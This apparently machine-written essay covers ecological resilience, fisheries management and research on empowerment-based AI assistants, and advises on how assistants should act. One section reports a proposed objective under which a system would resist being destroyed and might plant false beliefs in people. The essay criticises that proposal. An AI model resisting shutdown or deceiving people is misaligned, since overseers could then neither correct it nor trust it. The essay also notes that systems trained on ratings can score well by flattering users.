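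When an ecosystem becomes more fragile, the people who depend on it can too. In eastern Canada, spraying against the spruce budworm, an insect that strips trees of their needles, protected the timber supply in the 1950s and 1960s. The pulp industry built more mills because the supply looked secure. But moderate infestation spread through large areas of ageing forest, so an outbreak would do more damage to both the forest and the industry. On the west coast of North America, hatcheries made salmon catches larger and more predictable. Fishing increased as a result, which wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks and left the industry dependent on a few artificial ones.

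Holling concludes that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience in whatever part of a system people control. He supports this by comparing the ranges of internal temperature that animals can survive: about 40°C for land animals that don't regulate their temperature, about 30°C for cold-blooded animals in water, and only about 20°C for birds and mammals. "Inevitably" is too strong a conclusion to draw from three groups that differ in many other ways. Reducing variability is also plainly good in some cases, such as ensuring that people eat regularly, because missing meals doesn't make them more resilient.

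Birds and mammals do very well despite their narrow range of body temperature, because they have several overlapping ways to control it. Holling counts five, from sweating to burning energy, none of them especially efficient. Each works best under somewhat different conditions, so when one fails, another usually still works. Likewise, 35 bird species eat budworm larvae in the Canadian forests, and they respond to different densities of prey. An assistant that keeps something stable for a principal should worry if that stability depends on a single method, especially if the method is the assistant itself.

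### Adaptive management

In the budworm case, managers learned from a crisis. A forest inventory in the late 1970s confirmed model predictions that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills, and a new law reorganised how the province of New Brunswick licensed and managed its forests. Adaptive management is meant to produce such lessons deliberately and with less harm. Managers write down rival explanations of how the system works, choose an action that is safe under all of them but should turn out differently under each, monitor the result and revise the plan.

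Suppose fish numbers are falling in the bay's six inlets. The biologists blame fishing and the fishers blame a shortage of food. Both explanations fit the past. The manager could test them by closing three inlets for three years and keeping a low quota in the other three. This is safer than doubling the catch in some inlets, which would also be informative but might cause a collapse. The closed inlets should end up with about 30 per cent more fish than the open ones if the biologists are right, but only about 5 per cent more if the fishers are right.

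Even this difference is hard to see in surveys with a 20-point error. Suppose the manager starts undecided and the surveys show a difference of exactly 30 per cent.

| Design | Probability that fishing is the cause |
|---|---|
| One closed inlet and one open, each surveyed once | 60% |
| Three closed and three open, each surveyed once | 76% |
| Three closed and three open, each surveyed four times | 99% |

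The closure costs the fleet the same whether the manager surveys the inlets once or four times, so doing too few surveys wastes most of what the fishers gave up. The manager should also decide beforehand what quota each result would lead to. If the quota would be the same whatever the result, there is no point in closing the inlets.

The approach also suits a person who doesn't know why something in their life is going wrong. Someone who sleeps badly might blame coffee or late work, and an assistant could suggest giving up each in alternate weeks and keeping a record of how they sleep. Unlike the six inlets, one person can't test different changes separately at the same time, but repeating the comparison partly makes up for this.

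Managers praise adaptive management far more often than they carry it out. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. The true number is probably higher, because some managers may have learned a great deal without publishing it. In an opinion piece that cites studies of restoration projects, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, attributes the problem to a lack of money for monitoring and for changing course afterwards. This explanation is plausible because the action produces something to show in the first year, while the monitoring becomes useful only later. An assistant could help a good deal just by keeping the records and reminding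 people what they had agreed to check.

### Rehearsing the rules for New England herring

Some mistakes are too harmful to learn from by making them. Fisheries managers can first test their rules in a computer simulation, a procedure called management strategy evaluation. The program simulates the fish, the errors in counting them, the quota a rule would set from those counts, and the catch. It repeats this over many years for each rule, under several theories of how the fish population behaves, then scores the results against the goals of different groups.

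In 2016 the New England Fishery Management Council, which sets policy for fisheries in federal waters there, used management strategy evaluation for Atlantic herring. Herring feed tuna, seabirds and whales, and the lobster industry uses them as bait. The Council held two workshops that anyone could attend, which Feeney, Boelke and colleagues describe in *Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management* (2019). Most earlier evaluations had relied on a few chosen representatives. About 65 people came to each workshop, including herring fishers, lobstermen, anglers, whale-watching businesses and conservationists. The participants proposed the objectives and the kinds of rule to test.

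*The dream and the reality* (2019), a companion paper by Deroba, Gaichas and colleagues, describes the modelling. They tested 5,460 rules under eight theories of the stock. Each theory combined high or low productivity, fast or slow growth, and surveys that were right on average or 60 per cent too high. They simulated each rule under each theory 100 times, for 150 years each time. They scored the last 50 years on measures that included the catch, how much it varied, fishery closures, revenue, and how often terns (small seabirds) raised at least one chick per nest.

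| Type of rule | How it sets the quota | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Constant catch | The same tonnage every year | Steady catches, but fewer versions came near the maximum yield, and more were bad for terns |
| Conditional constant catch | The same tonnage unless that would take too large a share of the stock | Steady but lower catches, and good for terns |
| Stock-based with a brake | Follows the stock, but changes by at most 15% at each three-year reset | Steady but lower catches, more versions bad for terns, and revenue that often failed to settle |
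| Stock-based without a brake | Follows the stock, with a reset every one, three or five years | Many versions near the maximum yield with almost no closures, and mostly good for terns |

The Council dropped the first three types. The results for constant catch fit Holling's warning about fixed yields, although these simulations had no second stable state for the herring to shift into. Surprisingly, resetting the quota every three or five years gave the fleet some stability with little harm to the other goals, but it made low stocks somewhat more common for the same catch.

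The evidence for effects on predators is weaker. Modelled tuna and dogfish hardly responded to the choice of rule, but Deroba and colleagues had to assume an unspecified mechanism by which herring keep dogfish alive. The link they fitted between herring numbers and tern chicks was not statistically significant, and they lacked the data to model whales in the same way. A quota for the whole coast also could not address the complaint that boats were emptying small areas for a few weeks at a time, and several people left the first workshop when they realised this.

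The workshops also ran into common problems with asking people what they want. Some participants treated the exercise as a negotiation and exaggerated their preferences or refused to state them. They became more open when they understood that the modellers were looking for rules that would meet their criteria. An assistant that relied on the herring fishers' first answer would have served them very badly. They said they could put up with frequent closures, but they meant the usual kind, when the fleet reaches its quota before the end of the year. They were alarmed to learn that the modellers meant a whole year with a quota of zero.

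The simulations scored the options, but the Council's members still had to decide how to weigh terns against herring catches. They cut the list to ten rules in 2017 and chose a slight variation on one of them in 2018. The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) adopted it in January 2021, in *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions*. According to NMFS, the rule allows fishing at 80 per cent of the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield, as long as the stock is at least half the size that supports that yield. Below half, the permitted rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the stock is at 10 per cent of that size.

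NMFS had already declared the herring overfished in October 2020. A 2024 assessment put the breeding stock at 26 per cent of the size that supports the maximum yield, after NMFS corrected for a model that had overestimated the stock. The agency has moved the target date for recovery from 2026 to 2028 and then, in its *2025-2027 Atlantic Herring Specifications*, to 2031.

The rule can't have caused a decline that began before it took effect. At 26 per cent, it cuts the permitted fishing rate to about a third of the rate for maximum yield, as the Council intended. But if a survey overestimated that stock by 60 per cent, the rule would allow about twice the fishing rate on an inflated estimate of the fish, and so roughly three times the proper catch. The simulations included errors of this size, but they kept growth and natural death rates fixed during each run, so they could not show what happens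 when the sea becomes worse for herring. The results covered only the last 50 years of each run, which left out the transition from the present stock. After public pressure, managers also asked for short-term projections. Simulations are most useful for discarding rules that fail even under simplified conditions. The rules that pass still need regular review, and in June 2026 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission published a new herring assessment that uses a different model.

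### Slack, savings and several sources of support

People and organisations can be resilient in both of Holling's senses. Suppose someone loses an eight-hour working day to illness. With four spare hours a week, they catch up in two weeks. With one spare hour it takes eight weeks, and with none they never catch up. Slack speeds recovery, as a lower quota does in the bay, while savings mainly determine how large a loss they can survive. Someone with a packed diary and a year's rent in the bank recovers slowly but is hard to ruin. An assistant that fills every gap in a calendar because the gaps look unproductive slows recovery, just as raising the quota to 124 does in the bay.

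Having several sources of support helps in a different way. Suppose a company has one customer, who has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. If it had five equal customers, each with the same independent chance of leaving, it would lose at least one in 41 per cent of years. But if it could survive losing two, its chance of failing would drop from 10 per cent to just under 1 per cent. The benefit is smaller if the customers are likely to leave for the same reason. Five airlines would all cut their spending in the same crisis, just as 35 kinds of bird would be little protection against budworm if a single cold spring killed them all.

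A company can test some of this by switching off one server on a quiet morning and timing how long the staff take to restore it. With a person, an assistant can usually only watch. If someone who used to get over a bad week in two days now takes ten, that is worth mentioning to them, but the herring and lake data are a reason not to read much into a few observations.

Slack uses up time or money that could have gone towards something the principal wants. It is most clearly worthwhile when their goals conflict or are still unsettled, because it can serve whichever goal comes to matter most. Even then, the principal should decide how much to set aside, since some people would rather finish writing a novel than be ready for every emergency.

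### Bad states can be resilient too

Increasing resilience sometimes entrenches misery instead of helping, because harmful conditions can be resilient too. Addictions survive repeated attempts to quit. A corrupt government with several sources of income and loyal police may outlast repeated protests. The shrubs that replace overgrazed grassland are often very hard to remove. *Ecological resilience* gives the example of a thriving city that falls into a poverty trap.

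The bay also has a bad state, in which it has no fish. At a quota of 120, the full bay collapses if it loses more than 200 tonnes of fish. Refilling the empty bay under the same quota would take more than 400 tonnes added at once, because the fleet would fish out any smaller stock. By Holling's measure, the empty bay is twice as resilient as the full one, so an assistant told to maximise resilience would have no reason to restock it.

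One reply is that people should protect the resilience of a function they value, such as clean water or honest courts, rather than of whatever state the system is in. This is sensible, but people must still decide which functions matter and to whom. Officials in a ministry funded by bribes would probably call its steady income a vital function. Citizens would disagree, and measuring how well the regime withstands shocks cannot settle the disagreement. Resilience can guide an assistant only after somebody has judged that a state is worth keeping, or that nearly all the competing goals depend on it, as they do on the bay having fish.

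The same analysis can also help a person or system leave a bad state. Closing the fishery reduces the amount of fish needed to restart the bay's population from 400 tonnes to almost nothing, so a small restocking that would have failed before can now succeed. Similarly, someone who wants to stop drinking may get further by changing what keeps the habit going, such as an evening routine or a circle of friends who meet in bars, than by another effort of willpower. The assistant would then be deliberately weakening a resilient part of that person's life, which it should do only if they want it to. Emergency savings could pay for treatment or for drink, so the assistant should consider which state even ordinary reserves are likely to support.

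## Helping by keeping options open

Money is useful to someone who hasn't decided what they want, because it doesn't commit them to any one use. Shah's shortcut for helping a country relied on this idea. An assistant can also try to protect or widen a person's choices directly. Economists have worked out when doing so is worthwhile, and AI researchers have trained assistants to do it.

### What a later choice is worth

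Suppose someone books a holiday in January and travels in August. There is a 60 per cent chance that by then they will want the sea and a 40 per cent chance they will want the mountains. The trip they want will be worth 10 to them and the other 2. A ticket to the sea is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, and a ticket to the mountains 5.2. A ticket that lets them choose in August is worth 10, so they should pay up to 3.2 more for it than for the sea ticket. If they already knew they would want the sea, the flexible ticket would be worth no more to them than the sea ticket.

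Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between sets of options now and pick one option from the set later. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any part of it, and may like two sets combined better than either alone. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's formula for the value of a set $A$ as

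$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

where $s$ runs over the tastes the person might have later, $\mu(s)$ is the weight on each taste, and $u_s(x)$ is the worth of option $x$ to someone with that taste. The holiday has two tastes, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An assistant can use the formula without knowing which taste the person will turn out to have.

Keeping a choice open often means giving something up in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined this trade-off for irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Suppose a town can drain a marsh this year or wait for a survey that will show whether the marsh protects it from floods. The drained land would be worth 10 as farmland, or 11 if the town drains it now and gains an extra harvest. The intact marsh is worth 20 if it prevents floods, which is 40 per cent likely, and nothing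 if it doesn't.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drain now | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Keep the marsh for good | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 |

A town that compared only the first two plans would drain the marsh, but waiting is worth 3 more. The extra harvest would have to be worth more than 4 to justify draining now. As with the photo library, the gain is the value of an answer, but here the answer arrives without anyone interrupting the owner.

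Waiting therefore has no such value if it brings no new information. It can also be the irreversible choice, as it would be if the fleet kept overfishing the bay while its managers gathered better data. An assistant should ask which option it could undo later, counting doing nothing as one of the options.

### Measuring control in bits

Kreps's formula needs a list of possible tastes and a weight for each. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs neither, which they called empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in at one end and a later state of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the most information that the actions could carry about the later state:

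$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \left[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s) \right].$$

Here $A$ is the sequence of actions over the next $T$ steps, $S_T$ is the state at the end, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different end states are possible. The second subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person might use to choose their actions.

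When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can get to 4 rooms has 2 bits, and unlocking the way to 4 more raises that to 3. When results are partly random, counting states exaggerates the person's control. A switch with two positions gives its user 1 bit if it always works, 0.53 bits if it does the opposite of what the user wants one time in ten, and 0 bits if it does so half the time.

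Options that make no difference don't count either. One drawing in *AvE* shows a person facing four doors. One door is too small for them, and another leads to the same place as its neighbour. An assistant that opened all four would empower the person no more than one that opened only the two useful ones.

### Assistants that don't guess the goal

In *AvE*, the assistant's reward is an ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a chosen weight. The first test put a simulated person in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. The assistants it was compared with tried to infer the goal from the person's moves.

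| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred the person's goal failed by moving a block onto the goal location. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither did anything useful before time ran out. An assistant that valued empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the way. Inference is faster when the list of candidate goals is short and includes the person's actual goal, but much riskier when that goal is missing from the list.

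Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the copilot estimated it by simulating ten random flights from each position and measuring the spread of their end points. Players landed 17 per cent of the time with a copilot trained without a bonus for empowerment and 33 per cent with one trained with it. The second copilot had learned to slow the craft down and steady it.

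Both copilots also earned rewards for landing in the right place, so the study shows that empowerment can improve training that already includes a goal, but not that it can replace the goal. When the empowerment bonus had too much weight, the copilot took over and hovered. The empowerment measure probably encourages hovering, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground.

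Estimating empowerment from random flights works poorly in larger worlds and gives credit for places nobody wants to go. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to maximise "effective empowerment", the information a person's actions carry about later states when the person behaves as usual. Unlocking a cellar that the person never visits raises empowerment in the original sense but not effective empowerment.

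Their assistant learns to make two predictions about the future, only one of which takes the person's latest action into account. Its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two predictions gave to the state the person ends up in. If that state had a probability of 0.2 according to the prediction that ignored the action and 0.8 according to the one that included it, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 2 bits. The reward is zero if the state was equally likely whatever the person did.

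Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well, and $J$ is the reward they achieve on average. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the average covers every reward function over the states of the world, all equally likely, and any one person cares about only a few of these. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt the same bound, with similar assumptions, to measure the power of an AI agent rather than its user.

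The assistant did well in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, though the other cook was a program rather than a person. In a cramped kitchen its team scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards, 5 for the earlier empowerment method and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. The random assistant is the more telling comparison because it beat the other two there, and the new method improved on its scores by 21 to 40 per cent across three kitchens. In one run the new assistant followed the cook's lead by waiting until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, although a different pot was nearly full.

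The drawback of relying on usual behaviour is that if someone always does the same thing in a given situation, their action is completely predictable, so their effective empowerment there is zero however many options they have. An assistant would therefore see no benefit in unlocking a door that the person stopped trying to open years ago.

### Writing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. These models often start well but then go on to write a function the programmer didn't want. The researchers reasoned that the influence of a person's next words on the result, measured in bits, can't exceed the uncertainty about those words. Writing predictable text therefore gives programmers little power, so the assistant can write it for them, but it should stop where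 they have a real decision to make.

The researchers built training examples without ratings from people, by cutting existing programs at random points and using a language model to estimate the probability of what came next. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above $2^{-\eta}$, for a chosen $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.32$, the minimum is about 80 per cent. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98, 95, 90 and 40 per cent, the first three together have a probability of 84 per cent and all four only 34 per cent, so the assistant writes only the first three.

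On 554 programming problems, one small model trained this way more than doubled a simulated programmer's success rate compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried the trained model and a version without this training for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The version without this training was limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, limited length |
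|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted fewer suggestions from it, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant, so they seem to have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The other assistant made more and longer suggestions, so the study can't separate the effect of fewer interruptions from that of empowerment. The trained assistant could also make less certain suggestions than the one in the simulations. With $\eta = 4$, it could continue a suggestion until the total probability fell to about 6 per cent.

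Unpredictable text isn't always important, either. A variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to the program, while a predictable line may settle something the programmer should think about, such as whether to store passwords unencrypted. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems, where such decisions rarely come up.

### Bystanders

An assistant that widens its user's choices may narrow other people's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. They studied the problem on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes, and trained assistants on 400 random layouts. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with a trained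 assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, but some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal, or built a narrow passage and blocked it. When assistants that served the user's goal could freeze the bystander, they did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants that maximised empowerment already assumed in their calculations that the bystander would wander, so they had less to gain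 from freezing the bystander.

The figures count any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose effects on bystanders were as often good as bad would score about 50 per cent. Only the 96 per cent figure is clearly higher. The drop is also measured against an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident, even though the bystander was no worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

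One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a further test on 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward.

Adding up bits has a flaw too, because it ignores how options are divided between people. Suppose an assistant can raise one person from 4 reachable states to 8 by reducing another from 4 to 2. The first gains a bit and the second loses one, so the total stays at 4 bits and the assistant has no reason to prefer either arrangement, even though the person left with 2 states would probably prefer the original one.

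### A fair measure of many people's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to design a measure that treats such losses as serious. They derive formulas from conditions that a good measure should satisfy.

The first step is to estimate how well each person could achieve each goal they might conceivably have. For a goal $g$, the capability $C_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, discounted for delay. A person's power is then

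$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham require the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and they suggest 2. With that value, someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals has 0 bits.

To combine people, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

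where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the weakest. If $\xi = 1$ and everyone's options are certain, each person adds one divided by their number of options to the sum, and the system tries to keep the sum small. Two people with 4 options each give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. After the trade from 4 and 4 to 8 and 2, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, so the system rejects the trade. It would do so however many options the first person gained, because the second person's share alone is already 1/2. With $\xi = 3$, no gain to seven people who start with two options each could justify taking away an eighth person's only alternative. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, and defend it as a way of protecting minimal individual rights.

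A similar formula combines $P$ over time and across uncertain futures:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here $\gamma_r$ discounts later times, $\eta$ penalises ups and downs, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. Two years at 2 bits are better than a year at 3 followed by a year at 1, unless the system discounts heavily. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise ups and downs, since the conditions alone would also permit formulas that ignore or even favour them. The system favours actions that raise $L$ but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something.

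They work out what such a system would do in several simple cases. It would limit the number of options, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If someone chooses according to the noisy-rational formula with a reliability of 2, two options give them the equivalent of 1.55 certain goals, six give 2.13 and twenty give 1.57, so the system would offer about six. Channel capacity doesn't account for such mistakes, so a system that maximised it would favour twenty.

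The system would also ask before acting on an order that might be a slip. If a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay is discounted by 1 per cent, asking for one confirmation raises their chance of getting what they meant, after the discount for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly. Where possible, the system would make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

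The system's response to being switched off is more worrying. It would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it heavily or paused it often, but it would usually stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it forms no beliefs about what people want, so it can't learn from a press of the switch that they would be happier without it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power by the system's measure. This is a weak defence, because people may need to destroy a system precisely when its measure is wrong.

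So far the proposal is only theory, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break it. The assistant doesn't have to guess people's goals, but it still needs a model of how they would behave if they had each possible goal. That model is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and behaviour alone can't reveal it.

### Options people would rather not have

In Kreps's model an extra option never does harm, because the person can ignore it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, such as the walker who took a long detour around the donut store and would have been better off if it had been closed. A smoker who throws away their cigarettes is also removing an option on purpose, and an assistant that simply maximised options would replace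 them.

Many of the things people value most close off alternatives. Myers and colleagues see this as perhaps the main danger of maximising empowerment, and point out that a family that decides to have a child has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason. Maximising empowerment has the same fault here as in the lunar lander, where it favoured hovering over landing.

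A better rule is for the assistant not to close options on its own initiative, but to help the person close them when asked. It can look for a version of the commitment that the person could still get out of, such as renting in a new city for six months before buying a house there. But some commitments are pointless if they are easy to escape. A smoker may want the assistant to refuse them cigarettes even when they plead, which raises the same problem as Alice's request about fast food.

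Any count of options also depends on how finely someone divides them. A person who can choose between eight kinds of tea but can't visit their friends has 3 bits, while someone who can either drink the one tea they have or visit a friend has 1 bit. To avoid listing goals by hand, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the system's model of the world as a possible goal. But a person or training process still determines whether that model distinguishes between teas.

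They also mention a compromise, in which the system weights the possible goals by what it has learned about the person. It would simply pursue one goal, like an ordinary assistant, if that goal had all the weight, and would only protect options if the weights were equal. With weights between these extremes, it could learn that friends matter more than an eighth kind of tea without knowing which friend the person will want to see.

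## Acting when goals change, and when help changes them

An assistant that keeps options open leaves the final choice to the person's future self, but its help may influence what that future self wants. A piano and good lessons may lead someone to love music, and frequent offers of bets on their phone may lead them to love gambling. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that even an ordinary choice can change what someone wants. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. So an assistant that helps an undecided person pick a career will probably also affect how much they want that career.

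Even when the assistant can tell that goals have really changed, and that it isn't just seeing a series of mistakes, it still has to decide whether to judge its help by the earlier goals or the later ones.

### Reward functions that can move

Carroll and colleagues describe this problem with a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, and it has one fixed reward function. The dynamic version has these parts:

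- a set of world states $S$ and a set $A$ of actions the assistant can take;
- a set $\Theta$ of mental states the person could be in, where a mental state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how they judge outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each mental state;
- a transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, which gives the probability of each next world state and each next mental state.

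Here the assistant's actions can change $\theta$, unlike in the assistance game. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no plan is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Suppose that before two periods begin, an assistant can either change someone or leave them as they are. Each option has one value per period for the original self and another for the changed self.

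| Option | Value per period to the original self | Value per period to the changed self |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 5 | 4 |
| Change them | 2 | 9 |

If the self who lives through each period judges it, changing the person scores 18 and leaving them unchanged scores 10. If the original self judges both periods, the scores are 4 and 10. If the changed self judges both options, they are 18 and 8. A rule that requires both selves to agree therefore doesn't select either option.

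These numbers could describe someone who dislikes exercise and becomes a keen runner, or someone with no interest in slot machines who becomes hooked on them. Most people would welcome the first change but not the second, so a formula that uses only the numbers will get one of the cases wrong. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their main example, in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change. The same mathematics can also describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

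The totals also assume that 9 points to the changed self are worth more than 5 to the original. As with the crops and fish in the reservoir, the two selves' scores may not share a common scale. If the changed self's scores were half as large, changing the person would lose 9 to 10 when the self living in each period scores that period, although the changed self would prefer the change just as clearly.

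### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies who judges. The table applies them to the example, assuming that the person would not have changed without the assistant.

| Objective | Who judges | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each moment | Change | Rewards the assistant for making people easier to please |
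| Final reward | The self at the end, looking back on everything | Change | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave | Can lock in old goals |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the assistant | Leave | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self of each moment, but the assistant must not alter how the person's goals develop | Leave | May forbid almost any action |
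| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Depends on how fast the change works | Makes the assistant less capable and still allows some bad influence |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has singled out | Either | Somebody has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, compared with doing nothing | Leave | Often permits only inaction |

Some existing systems resemble the first two rows. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time counts each click as the user makes it, which is close to real-time reward. Developers train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer, which is closer to final reward. In both cases, the system can score well by changing the person who scores it, for instance by flattering them.

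Carroll and colleagues show that initial reward can still lead an assistant to push people to change, although it looks safer because the assistant gains nothing from new goals. In their adaptation of a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if his assistant motivates him to become one. An assistant that serves his initial goal makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is. Initial reward can also entrench a bad starting point. If a user of a therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when it learns his preferences, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

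Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans helps only sometimes. Suppose the change in the example takes a whole period to work, so the original self gets a reward of 2 in the first period. An assistant that looks one period ahead compares 2 with 5 and leaves the person alone. One that looks two periods ahead compares 2 + 9 = 11 with 10 and changes them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of cases with two selves and a one-way change. If the changed self's long-run average reward is higher than the original's could be, an assistant that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. But a system has to plan further ahead to avoid clickbait, which gets a click at once and loses the user's trust later.

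Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD themselves. It allows a plan $\pi$ only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Of the plans that pass, the assistant picks one that is Pareto-optimal for the possible selves. If changing the person were worth 6 a period to the original self instead of 2, both selves would prefer the change and the assistant could go ahead. With the original numbers, the two selves disagree, so ParetoUD requires the assistant to do nothing and keep the status quo.

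This is a reasonable safeguard for a new assistant. It is harder to apply to one that has managed someone's diary for ten years, because withdrawing would also change the person, and it is no longer clear what counts as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real life. They think influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they want to govern it instead of trying to prevent it.

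### Giving every self a weight

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that when a person's values change over time, a rational choice should not rely on a single judge but follow a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves.

If the original self has weight $w$ and the changed self has weight $1-w$, changing the person is worth $4w + 18(1-w)$ and leaving them unchanged is worth $10w + 8(1-w)$. With equal weights, changing them is worth 11 and leaving them unchanged is worth 9. Changing them is worth more as long as the original self has less than 62.5 per cent of the weight.

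This approach works best for changes that will happen anyway. A thirty-year-old deciding how much to save for retirement can give some weight to what they will want at seventy, and nobody has shaped those later wants to sway the decision. The approach is more dangerous when the assistant can choose which future self the person becomes, because it could outweigh the person's current goals by creating a self who values the change extremely highly. If the assistant could make the changed self value the change at 32 a period instead of 9, changing the person would come out as the better option even if the original self had 90 per cent of the weight. To prevent this, the assistant would have to exclude future selves that it had produced by unacceptable means, which requires a way to tell which means are acceptable.

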